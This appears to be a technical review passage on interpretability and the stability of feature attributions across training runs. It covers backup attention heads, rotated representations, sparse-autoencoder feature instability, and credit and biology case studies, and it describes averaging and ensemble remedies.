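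Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name-movers. A backup's effect grows, while an irrelevant head's effect stays near zero. This method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. The result depends on which heads are removed first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

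*The Hydra Effect* (2023) had already described this kind of compensation in language models, where a later layer appears to take over when researchers remove a layer of attention heads. A component's direct contribution to the output is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its removal causes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the gap between these quantities. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

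### Compensation without a spare

Self-repair can occur without a backup component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the main signal, and that this opposition disappears when the signal does.

They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this core signal, the researchers varied its strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They modelled another unit's contribution as a straight line:

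E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core signal is absent, and γ is its response to that signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected units connected to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not apply to other units. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also had contributions that varied linearly with the core signal, and all seven were counterweights.

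A counterweight may or may not be redundant. Suppose the core contributes 10 and γ = −4:

| The unit's own contribution | Its total in the intact model | Output | Output without the core | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, the core contributes 10 directly, but removing it lowers the output by only 6, so self-repair is 4. In the first case, the unit only opposes the core and has no information of its own, so nothing can replace the core. In the second, the unit also carries some information from another source. Its own contribution and its opposition to the core cancel, so it appears dormant, then appears to switch on when the core is removed.

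The second case shows how Gong and colleagues could find heads that look like dormant backups even if, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, nothing switches on. It also means measuring self-repair alone can't show how redundant a network is.

### The same information in rotated coordinates

All the circuits and backups above are from trained networks. Comparing separately trained networks is harder because their hidden units have no common numbering, and matching the units may not be enough to make the networks comparable.

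Suppose a layer produces a list of activities h, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. A rotation R mixes the activities without changing lengths or angles, and its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. If one network stores Rh instead of h and uses the weights WRᵀ instead of W, the next layer receives

WRᵀRh = Wh

which is the same as before. With two units and a rotation of 45 degrees, the activities (1, 0) become about (0.71, 0.71). One network seems to use a single unit and the other seems to use both, but they compute the same function. As with a split unit, the scores for individual units change but the input attributions don't.

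In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained transformers differ largely in this way. McCann studied nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, trained with different seeds, and several small transformers trained to process brackets. The main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that encodes hidden activities as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activities from those features.

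In most layers, an autoencoder trained on one Pythia model reconstructed the activations of other Pythia models less accurately than always guessing the average would. McCann then rotated the other model's activations to match the first model's as closely as possible, using one rotation for each pair of models and each layer. With these rotations, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, which suggests that training does not favor any particular set of coordinates.

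Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared computation than it seems. In the small transformers, the autoencoder explained 98–99% of the variance in rotated activities from another network, but it also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activities. A rotation that matches the broad shape of the two sets of activities could therefore account for most of the reconstruction.

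A stricter test compares when individual features are active. Before rotation, the correlation between a feature's activity in two Pythia models was close to zero. After rotation, it averaged 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore explains part of the difference between these models, but much of it remains.

The small transformers provide the most direct evidence that internals differ across runs. McCann aligned four of them with a fifth and measured the effect of removing each of ten components. Within each aligned pair, these effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks' outputs were nearly identical in three of the four pairs. Imperfect alignment could explain some of this, since the weights still differed greatly after alignment. McCann did not compare input attributions, so those may or may not have differed.

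### When the interpreting tool has a seed

Training a sparse autoencoder also involves random choices. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features.

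Each feature in an autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting it and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, once with each set of weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, 42% of features met this standard. When nine autoencoders were compared, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so one autoencoder can miss features that people would find meaningful.

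This instability comes from the tool, like explainer noise in SHAP. The language model and its input attributions stay the same throughout, so the 30% figure does not measure how much two training runs of Llama would differ.

Changing only an autoencoder's settings can greatly affect its stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied how many features could be active at once. With 64 active features, about 64% of all features were stable across seeds, compared with 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training method makes autoencoders with different seeds agree more.

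Feature stability also depends on the language model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and on a version with random weights. Many features were stable for the trained model, but few were for the random one, so stable features seem to reflect something the language model has learned. The paper also finds that groups of features can be reproducible when single features aren't, just as two pairs of arrows can lie in the same plane without sharing a direction. Similarly, the total attribution of a group of correlated input features can be steady even when the individual attributions aren't.

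McCann also found that autoencoders trained on different Pythia models had very similar writing weights, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between matched features. This is puzzling because the same direction should mean different things in each model if the models' coordinates really are random rotations of each other. The similarity might come from the autoencoders' starting weights. *Aligned Training* attributes the apparent stability of another type of autoencoder to shared starting weights, but it is unknown whether this explains McCann's result.

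### Similar maps, different routes

An input gradient sums the contributions of every route between a feature and the output. In a ReLU network, each route contributes the product of the weights along it if all its units are active. Two routes that contribute 3 and −1 give a gradient of 2, and so do two routes that contribute 1 each. The attribution map shows only the total, so splitting a hidden unit can change the routes without changing the map.

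*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes an attribution as a probability distribution over paths from the output back to the input, and compares two networks directly by computing the distance between their distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no paths in common. The framework covers input gradients and a family of LRP rules.

The experiment compared trained image classifiers with copies whose weights were randomized one layer at a time. The routes changed greatly after the first layer was randomized, but some maps changed much less. For a vision transformer, one LRP map still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original after all the weights were randomized. Across images, map similarity was almost unrelated to route similarity, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.19.

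This is good evidence that similar attribution maps don't imply similar paths through the network. It isn't evidence about run-to-run instability, because the networks had random weights and were not retrained. The distance also depends on which hidden units a path passes through. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the paths but not the function, so comparing retrained networks with this measure would require matching their units first.

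Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation relies on the route the network used for the original image. They start from the insertion test, a common way to evaluate attributions. It reveals an image's pixels in order of their scores and records how quickly the network becomes confident in the original class. Zhang and McMillan created maps designed to do as well as possible on this test, and then checked the routes:

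1. On the original image, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time. Each time, they chose the channel whose removal lowered the class probability the most, and they stopped when the probability had halved.
2. They repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off and calculated how much of the original score remained.

For two convolutional networks, the optimised maps kept about 80% of their score, while most other methods' maps kept 36–46%. Switching off the same number of random channels left nearly all the score intact in every case. The optimised maps raised the network's confidence largely through channels that weren't essential for the original prediction. The same optimisation could make a network recognise the chosen class in an image that started completely black.

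Zhang and McMillan then restricted the optimisation so that it couldn't push hidden activities away from their values for the original image. The restricted maps kept only 36% and 42% of their scores in the two networks, like those of the other methods. But the restriction lowered the insertion score from 0.73 to 0.51 in one network and from 0.85 to 0.59 in the other.

These networks therefore have alternative routes that altered images can activate. But each network was fixed, and the unusual maps came from deliberate optimisation. The test is also limited because switching channels off can create unnatural hidden states. A version of the test for a vision transformer did not clearly separate the optimised maps from those of two existing methods.

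### Do spare routes make attributions unstable?

None of these studies shows that more redundant internal representations make input attributions less stable. Caraker and colleagues suggested that the instability arises because signals are spread over many hidden units, but this explanation still appears to be untested.

The small logic networks had far more circuits when their layers were wider, but wider image classifiers had more stable gradients. Although the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, having more circuits doesn't seem to be enough to make attributions unstable.

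A spare route can also affect different attribution methods differently. Take two features that are always equal in the data. One network might use x₁ and fall back on x₂ only if x₂ is much larger:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1)

The second term is always 0 in the data, like the unused unit in the earlier example, and here it acts as a dormant backup. Another seed might produce the same arrangement with the features swapped. The table gives the attributions at (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the baseline for methods that need one.

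| Network | Input gradient and integrated gradients | Interventional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| x₁, with x₂ as backup | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| x₂, with x₁ as backup | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) |

All four networks make the same predictions on the data. Without a backup, changing the seed can move all the credit from one feature to the other, whichever method is used. With a backup, the gradient-based scores are just as unstable, but the Shapley values hardly change because their calculation includes inputs that activate the backup. A backup that behaved differently in each run could instead make the Shapley values less stable.

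Gong and colleagues' experiment on backup heads could be adapted to measure this in real networks. After removing the name-movers, they froze the backups' outputs at their values for the intact model, and performance fell sharply. Researchers could train the same transformer with many seeds, find the main heads and backups in each, and compute Shapley values for the input words twice, once normally and once with the backups frozen at their values for the original input. Freezing leaves the prediction for that input unchanged but stops the backups from responding when words are missing. If the Shapley values then varied less between runs, the backups would have been adding to the instability, and if they varied more, the backups would have been reducing it. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the effect was specific to backups.

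## What the instability means in medicine, biology, finance and text

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and the attribution shows high debt as the main reason. Different people might use it to answer different questions:

- An auditor asks why this model made this decision.
- The applicant asks whether a retrained model would give the same reason, because paying off debt takes time and the bank may update its model in the meantime.
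- An economist asks what matters in the world, such as whether debt really makes people default.

The auditor can still get an answer despite run-to-run instability, because the network that made the decision is fixed. It relied on debt, even if another seed would have produced a network that relied on income. For the applicant, instability means that the reason may change if the network is retrained. It also weakens the economist's case, because when networks predict equally well for different reasons, their accuracy can't show which reason, if any, reflects how the world works.

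In medicine, too, a doctor can ask what raised one chest X-ray network's score for oedema, even though the attribution maps from the networks described earlier differed between runs. But those differences are a reason not to treat one network's map as a guide to the signs of the disease.

### Why this model made this decision

If the bank keeps the network, the background data and the explainer seed, anyone can reproduce the attribution, but it may not help answer practical questions about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a user can tell from attributions if increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and if small changes to the feature would affect the output at all. People seeking recourse need to know the direction of the effect to work out what they could change to get a better decision. Knowing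 whether a feature has any effect helps users find spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a network uses to predict disease.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the scores sum to the output minus its baseline value. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

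An example with one feature shows the difficulty. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and there are two models:

- f(x) = x, which rises everywhere.
- g(x), which rises with slope 3 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But increasing x beyond 1 raises f and lowers g. Adding the same functions of other features to both models leaves the two scores equal, because linearity keeps the score of x at 1.

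Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 concludes with probability p that the output is rising. The user is right with probability p if the model is f and 1 − p if it is g. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who guessed without looking at the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to tell apart. They assume that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the models can be flexible piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

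The theorem concerns the worst case, but the researchers also found that attributions fail on average, in theory for random polynomial models and in tests on eight datasets. The input gradient is more reliable for very small changes to the input. In the example, it is 1 for f and −1 for g. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. A bank could enter the application again with less debt and see whether the decision changes.

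The example also shows that a stable attribution can be uninformative. If one seed produced f and another produced g, the score would be 1 every time, but increasing x would help the applicant under one network and hurt them under the other.

### Whether a retrained model would give the same reason

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), measured how often the reasons for a prediction change between training runs. For each of three datasets, on missed credit-card payments, serious delinquency and car-insurance claims, they chose the best model settings, trained 100 models that differed only in their initial weights and batch order, and explained the predictions for 1,000 people. They used the same random samples to compute every model's Shapley values, so two models with identical outputs would have identical attributions.

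The table gives the probability that two of the models disagree about a person.

| Dataset | Top three features differ | Top five features differ | A sign reverses in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51% | 67% | 9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 47% | 10% |
| Porto Seguro Safe Driver | 43% | 61% | 0.6% |

Two lists count as different if even one feature or sign differs, so 51% doesn't mean half the features changed. A reversed sign is more serious, because a feature that raised a person's predicted risk under one model lowers it under another. The results also depend on the baseline, which in the table is 100 background rows. With the average applicant as the baseline, the top three features in the credit-card data differed in 72% of comparisons, and a sign reversed in the top five in 20%.

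A bank can't reliably find the affected applicants by looking for uncertain predictions. In two of the datasets, disagreement between the models' predicted probabilities was almost unrelated to agreement between their attributions, with rank correlations from −0.17 to 0.23. In Give Me Some Credit, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so uncertain predictions were a partial guide to unstable attributions.

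Recourse depends on the decision boundary, the line between approval and rejection. Brunet and colleagues argue that the nearest part of the boundary can move when a bank retrains its model, which could make earlier advice useless. They leave it to future work to measure how often this happens.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, were always equal in a bank's training data. An applicant has a value of 1 for both, and approval requires a score of 1.5. The bank's network uses x₁ alone as the score, so the bank advises the applicant to raise x₁ to 1.5. By the time the applicant has done so, the bank has retrained the network, and the new one uses only x₂. The applicant's score is still 1, and the bank rejects the application again.

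The advice was correct for the network it described. It failed because the applicant changed one feature without the other, and the data never constrained how a network should treat such a case. Raising both features to 1.5 would have worked under either network but taken more effort. Brunet and colleagues recommend at least telling people exactly what an explanation covers, since an explanation may have little value without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use.

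Developers who train many models can also choose one for its explanations. In a Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) call this a moral hazard. They trained networks to predict defaults among 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, varying the seed, the size of the hidden layers, the optimiser and other settings. Among the networks they regarded as equally good, the latest repayment status was the most important feature in 34% and the least important in another 34%. Sex was the most important in 9% or 12% (the paper gives both figures). A lender could pick a network whose explanations give little weight to sex, and those explanations could still be accurate for that network.

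These percentages may overstate the disagreement between good models. The researchers counted a network as high-performing if its accuracy was above 78%. But about 78% of the customers didn't default, so a model that predicted repayment for everyone would do almost as well. Some of the networks may have learned very little, in which case their rankings could be close to arbitrary.

The paper's main conclusion, that the networks have similar predictions but different explanations, also rests on a weak comparison. Kumar and colleagues rated the similarity of each pair of networks from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar. After adjusting for differences in settings, the average was 74 for predictions and 53 for explanations. But they scaled the two ratings separately, so a single pair with very different predictions would push all the other prediction ratings towards 100.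 Changing the seed lowered similarity by 8.3 points for predictions and only 3.9 for explanations. In a second experiment, on the returns of 75 shares, it lowered similarity more for explanations (6 to 8 points) than for predictions (1 to 4 points). The seed clearly affected the explanations, but the study doesn't establish that it affected them more than the predictions.

### Retraining only part of a network

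How much attributions vary between runs can depend on how much of the network is trained. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained classifiers to label French newspaper texts as information or opinion, starting from the pretrained language model CamemBERT. In one setup they trained all of its weights, and in the other they froze them and trained only a classification layer on top. They compared 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, using LRP to score the words.

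For one 51-word text, only 10 different words appeared among the models' seven highest-scoring words across 100 seeds when the language model was frozen. When all the weights were free to change, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven. A reader who saw only one explanation could not tell how many other words could have ranked in the top seven.

Bogaert and colleagues also point out that a signal-to-noise ratio can miss changes in how the words rank. Suppose four words have average scores of (4, 3, 2, 1) over two runs. The runs could be (5, 4, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1, 0), which rank the words identically, or (5, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 1, 2), which rank them differently. Each word has the same mean and spread in both cases, so the ratio is the same. The correlation of each run with the average differs, however. It is 1 for both runs in the first case, but 0.87 and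 0.6 in the second.

It is unclear whether readers need stable explanations at all, since people asked to explain the same classification might also choose different words. Such variation would make unstable explanations seem more natural, but it wouldn't help someone who needs to know what a retrained model will do.

Freezing most of the network probably also explains why attributions were steady in a study of images. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. They froze six pretrained image networks and trained a small network on top of each ten times, with a different seed and data split each time. Grad-CAM maps from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the six networks, and 0.78 and 0.85 for the other two. LIME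 maps had correlations between 0.76 and 0.88.

Grad-CAM combines the patterns that a late layer detects in an image. Here those patterns were identical in every run, and only their weights could change. The result is good evidence that retraining the final layers may leave a coarse map almost unchanged, but it doesn't show what would happen if the whole network were retrained. Replacing the frozen network changed the maps much more. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures agreed only moderately, and maps made by masking small patches of pixels had correlations near zero, except between the two closely related VGG networks.

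### What matters in the world

Biologists often use attributions to choose which molecules to study further. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* tests this use on lung cells infected with influenza. One dataset had 60 samples but thousands of measured proteins, lipids and metabolites. Each training step used every sample, so the ten runs for each condition differed only in their initial weights and dropout.

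The networks classified samples as infected or uninfected. A molecule that ranked near the top in one run could fall below the median in another. Some molecules usually ranked very low but occasionally ranked high, so a biologist who trained only one network might have selected them for an experiment.

The researchers then tested whether the selected molecules were useful for prediction. On a harder task, with samples from uninfected cells and cells infected with three viruses, they trained a random forest on only the top 10% of molecules. Its AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, averaged 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 with all the molecules. A shortlist can therefore predict about as well as the full set, even though another run would have produced a different shortlist. Good predictions show that a shortlist contains enough information, but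 not that its molecules matter more than those left out. Bensmail's gene panels, where the penalty rather than the seed changed the list, have the same limitation.

Changing the layer sizes had no consistent effect on how stable the molecule rankings were. The researchers added up to 4,000 random features to the metabolite data and measured how much the ranking of the real molecules changed. In one series, they also enlarged the part of the network that processed metabolites and shrank the part that processed proteins. When the protein layers started with 128 units, this resizing kept the ranking steadier, although accuracy fell. When those layers started with 512 units, the ranking was steadier without resizing.

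Some of the variation between runs could come from the attribution method. The study used a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, which can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. The same applies to the credit-default networks of Kumar and colleagues, and LRP has a similar weakness in the text classifiers. The figures from Brunet and colleagues are easier to interpret because their Shapley values depend only on the models' outputs.

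Rankings of individual molecules aren't always so unstable. *Causal Integrated Gradients* includes rankings of thousands of genes from networks trained with five seeds to predict whether blood cells have been exposed to interferon-beta, a protein that activates immune defences. With ordinary integrated gradients, the median standard deviation of a gene's percentile rank across seeds was usually about 0.1, compared with 0.278 for random rankings. With DeepSHAP, which is also based on DeepLIFT, it was between 0.12 and 0.19. These ranks are fairly steady, though a shift of ten percentile points among thousands of genes is still hundreds of places.

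The paper's own method was about as reproducible as integrated gradients but ranked different genes highest. It uses a map of which genes regulate which others, and gives a gene credit for effects that pass through the genes it regulates. On average, 94–100% of the ten genes that DeepSHAP and integrated gradients ranked highest for each cell type had changed their activity significantly after exposure, compared with 34–52% for the new method. The researchers explain that the new method looks for genes that drive the response, whereas the others mostly find genes that respond. A biologist has to choose between these two kinds of gene on grounds other than reproducibility.

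Among the image-authenticity networks, the two VGG networks produced some of the most stable maps, with correlations of 0.99 between seeds. But people's ratings of authenticity were closely related to their ratings of image quality, and once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). Someone who trusted the stable maps would have mistaken the parts of a picture that affect its apparent quality for signs of authenticity. The researchers therefore treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for drawing conclusions about human judgment.

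### Do coarser attributions vary less?

Attributions for broad groups of features might be more reproducible than scores for single features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) directly tests this on networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. Afifi trained six designs with four seeds each and used gradients to explain their decisions. The scores were then added up in two ways, by location and by broad group of features, such as time windows, or vehicle capacity and demand.

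Between two seeds, the most important location was the same in 50–52% of comparisons, depending on the design, and the most important group was the same in 63–99%. But there are only four groups, so networks that chose one at random would agree 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for 50 locations. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

(p − c) / (1 − c)

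is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. This gives about 0.5 for the locations. For the groups, it gives 0.98 in the most stable design but only 0.5 in the two least stable ones. Grouping therefore helped in four designs and made no real difference in the other two. Even this may be too favourable to the groups, because chance agreement is higher than 25% if one group usually dominates.

The dominant group also depended on the attribution method. For the design whose groups were most stable across retraining, gradients gave the largest share to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients gave it to time windows. A dispatcher could therefore get nearly the same answer from every retrained network but a different one after changing the method.

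A simple calculation shows when grouping should help. Suppose that two features' scores have the same variance s² over runs and a correlation of r. The variance of their total is

2s²(1 + r)

If credit only moves between the two features, the correlation r between their scores is −1 and the total doesn't vary. If the scores vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √2 times that of one score, but its mean doubles if the features are equally important, so the total varies less relative to its mean. If the scores rise and fall together, r is 1 and grouping the features doesn't reduce this relative variation.

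This assumes that the total keeps the signs of the scores. For two equal features with scores a and 1 − a, the signed total is always 1. Afifi summed the absolute values, which gives 1 when the scores are (1, 0) but 5 when they are (3, −2). This total can therefore vary even when the credit only moves within the group.

The evidence from images also partly favours coarse maps. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that image attributions may be more stable than text attributions because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. But when Woerl and colleagues fully retrained image classifiers, only Grad-CAM's coarse maps usually had more signal than noise. The gene rankings, however, were fairly steady without any grouping, so fine detail isn't always unstable.

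Shortening an explanation is different from making it coarser, and its effect on consistency depends on the measure. In the credit and insurance data, lists of three features differed less often than lists of five, partly because a longer list has more places to differ. In the 51-word text, the correlation with the average explanation rose as explanations grew to seven words, then levelled off.

Grouping works best when each group contains the features between which credit moves. Grouping features by correlation doesn't always achieve this. In the breast cancer networks of Caraker and colleagues, dozens of unstable pairs had features from different correlation groups, so credit may also have moved between groups.

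## Averaging over runs and other remedies

Adding up scores within groups of features can make attributions steadier, but it loses detail. Averaging over retrained networks keeps a score for every feature but requires more training.

### The square-root law

Suppose someone trains n networks on the same data with different seeds and averages their attributions for one input. Over runs, a feature's score has mean μ and variance σ². The runs are independent, so the sum of n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The mean is still μ, so

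SNR of the average = |μ| / (σ/√n) = √n · (SNR of one run)

The same law holds for a whole map and for the difference between two features' scores. The table starts from a single-run SNR of 0.4, close to what Woerl and colleagues measured for SHAP maps of image classifiers. Using the earlier formulas, one column gives the cosine similarity when 0.4 is the SNR of the whole map, and the other gives the flip rate when 0.4 is the SNR of the difference between two features' scores.

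| Runs averaged | SNR | Similarity of two averaged maps | Averages that reverse the pair's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 21% |
| 25 | 2 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.94 | below 0.01% |

Caraker and colleagues invert the law to calculate how many models to average for a given flip rate. For a flip rate of 5%, the number is 2.71 divided by the square of the pair's SNR, which gives 17 models for an SNR of 0.4. Worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data have an SNR of only about 0.15, so they would need about 120 models. In the tests, this pair still changed places 29.8% of the time with averages of 25 boosted-tree models, but never with averages of 50, for which the formula gives a flip rate of 14%. The zero may be an artefact, because if the test drew its ensembles from a pool of 50 models, every ensemble of 50 would be the same.

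If two features have the same mean score, averaging more runs doesn't settle their order, and each feature ranks higher in half of the averages. Caraker and colleagues therefore report a tie when the mean difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error, σ/√n. A tie means that the runs can't separate the features, which may still differ in importance. To reduce training, they suggest starting with 5 models and adding more, up to 25, only while some pairs remain unclear. They estimate that this would take about 12 models on average.

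### What a mean can hide

Suppose a feature's attribution is +1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half. Its mean is 0, the same as for a feature that no network uses, even though every network relies on this one. Averaging absolute values gives 1, which shows that the feature matters but not that its sign varies between runs.

Two equal features cause a similar problem. If half of the networks use only x₁ and the others only x₂, the average is (1/2, 1/2), which describes none of them. The median is worse here because, with an odd number of runs, the median score of x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, however many runs there are. A histogram of the scores over runs would reveal the two groups in both examples.

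### Selective ensembles

Black and colleagues propose an ensemble classifier that can abstain. They train networks with different seeds, and each network votes on the label. A binomial test then compares the vote counts of the top two labels, and the ensemble abstains if the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. With two classes, at least 9 of 10 networks must agree, or 15 of 20. Five networks are too few, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625.

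For any input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one most such networks would predict. In the experiments, among single networks that differed only in their seeds, at least two disagreed on 57% of test inputs in the German credit data and on 4–10% in six other datasets. Selective ensembles of 10 or more networks never returned conflicting labels. With 20 networks, they abstained on 16.5% of the German credit inputs and on 1–4% of inputs in the other datasets.

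Black and colleagues computed each ensemble's attributions by averaging its members' input gradients for the majority label. On key measures, agreement was about twice as high for ensembles as for single networks, averaged over the datasets. Most of this gain came from averaging, since abstaining helped noticeably more only where ensembles abstained often, as on German credit.

A selective ensemble shows whether retraining is likely to change the decision on a loan application, but not whether it would change the reason, because networks that reject the same loan for different reasons still agree in the vote. The same test could be applied to attributions. For example, 20 networks could vote on which of two features matters more, with an order reported only if at least 15 agree. The method requires 10 to 20 networks for every prediction, and another way to decide the cases where too few networks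 agree.

### Getting more from each trained network

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, try to get the benefit of a large ensemble from a few trained networks. They use two methods, separately and together:

- **Weight perturbation** adds small random noise to the weights or biases of one layer, many times over, and averages the resulting copies.
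- **Mode connectivity** joins two trained networks by a curve through the space of possible weights along which the loss stays almost constant. The networks at points on the curve join the ensemble.

They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. The table gives the average probability that, for a given person, two separate ensembles have the same top five features with the same signs. Each ensemble uses four trained networks. "Combined" means both methods together.

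| Dataset | SmoothGrad: single network | Plain ensemble | Combined | DeepSHAP: single network | Plain ensemble | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 6% | 25% | 55% | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German credit | 1% | 9% | 17% | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult income | 29% | 48% | 61% | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default credit | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 57% | 75% | 83% | 39% | 60% | 62% |

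The combined method helps much more with SmoothGrad than with DeepSHAP. For plain input gradients on the home equity data, the combined method reached about 40% agreement with two trained networks, while a plain ensemble needed 12 to reach the same level.

Perturbing the weights can't help a linear model, because noise with a mean of zero leaves the average weights unchanged, but in a ReLU network it smooths the sharp bends where units switch on and off. The gain therefore probably comes from smoothing each network's function rather than from finding new solutions. Ley and colleagues found that with more smoothing, agreement sometimes kept rising while accuracy fell, so they limited the loss of accuracy to one percentage point.

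Training a connected pair takes about as much computation as training two separate networks, but the extra copies make every prediction and explanation slower. The researchers left out weight decay and dropout so that explanations would vary more, so the gains may be smaller for networks trained in the usual way.

### The DASH pipeline

DASH, the averaging method of Caraker and colleagues, also exists as a longer procedure for boosted trees:

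1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, letting each tree see only 10–50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best.
3. From these, choose up to 30 that differ most in the features they use.
4. Average their SHAP values.

The comparison below gives the mean rank correlation between feature rankings from 50 repetitions. In the simulations, features in the same group had correlations of 0.9.

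| Data | Best of 30 tuned models | Average over 30 seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Simulated, linear | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |

Simple averaging over seeds provides most of the gain. Selecting models that differ from each other adds little, since a random choice from the filtered models scored 0.919 on the breast cancer data. The first column also overstates run-to-run instability in the strict sense, because each run included a new search for the best settings.

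In the linear simulation, DASH took about 3.2 times as long as standard practice, which already trains 30 models. It was faster than averaging over 30 seeds because it usually selected only 10 to 15 models to explain.

Averaging over models doesn't remove the influence of the training data. Caraker and colleagues crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much of the variation in importance came from each. Compared with the best single model, DASH reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%. Averaging over seeds can therefore show what models trained on one dataset rely on, but another sample could give a different answer.

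The pipeline also reports a stability index for each feature, which is the standard deviation of the feature's SHAP values across models divided by its importance. Caraker and colleagues present a high index as a sign of correlated features. But in the linear simulation, the index had a rank correlation of about −0.99 with true importance, so high values mostly identified unimportant features.

These tests used XGBoost. The square-root law applies equally to neural networks, but DASH's advantage over averaging across seeds may not, because DASH is designed to counter an effect of fitting trees one after another.

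### Reporting only what good models agree on

Averaging over runs always produces a ranking, even when there is no good reason for one. In the five-network example from the start, x₁ and x₂ play the same role, but their averaged SHAP values are 3.90 and 4.65. The averages also don't show that one of the networks ranked x₁ first.

Laberge and colleagues instead drop features whose attributions differ in sign between good models, then rank one remaining feature above another only if every good model does. In the example, x₄ drops out, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃, and x₁ and x₂ have no order between them. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. It never contradicts the average of models in the set, because if every model ranks one feature above another, so does the average.

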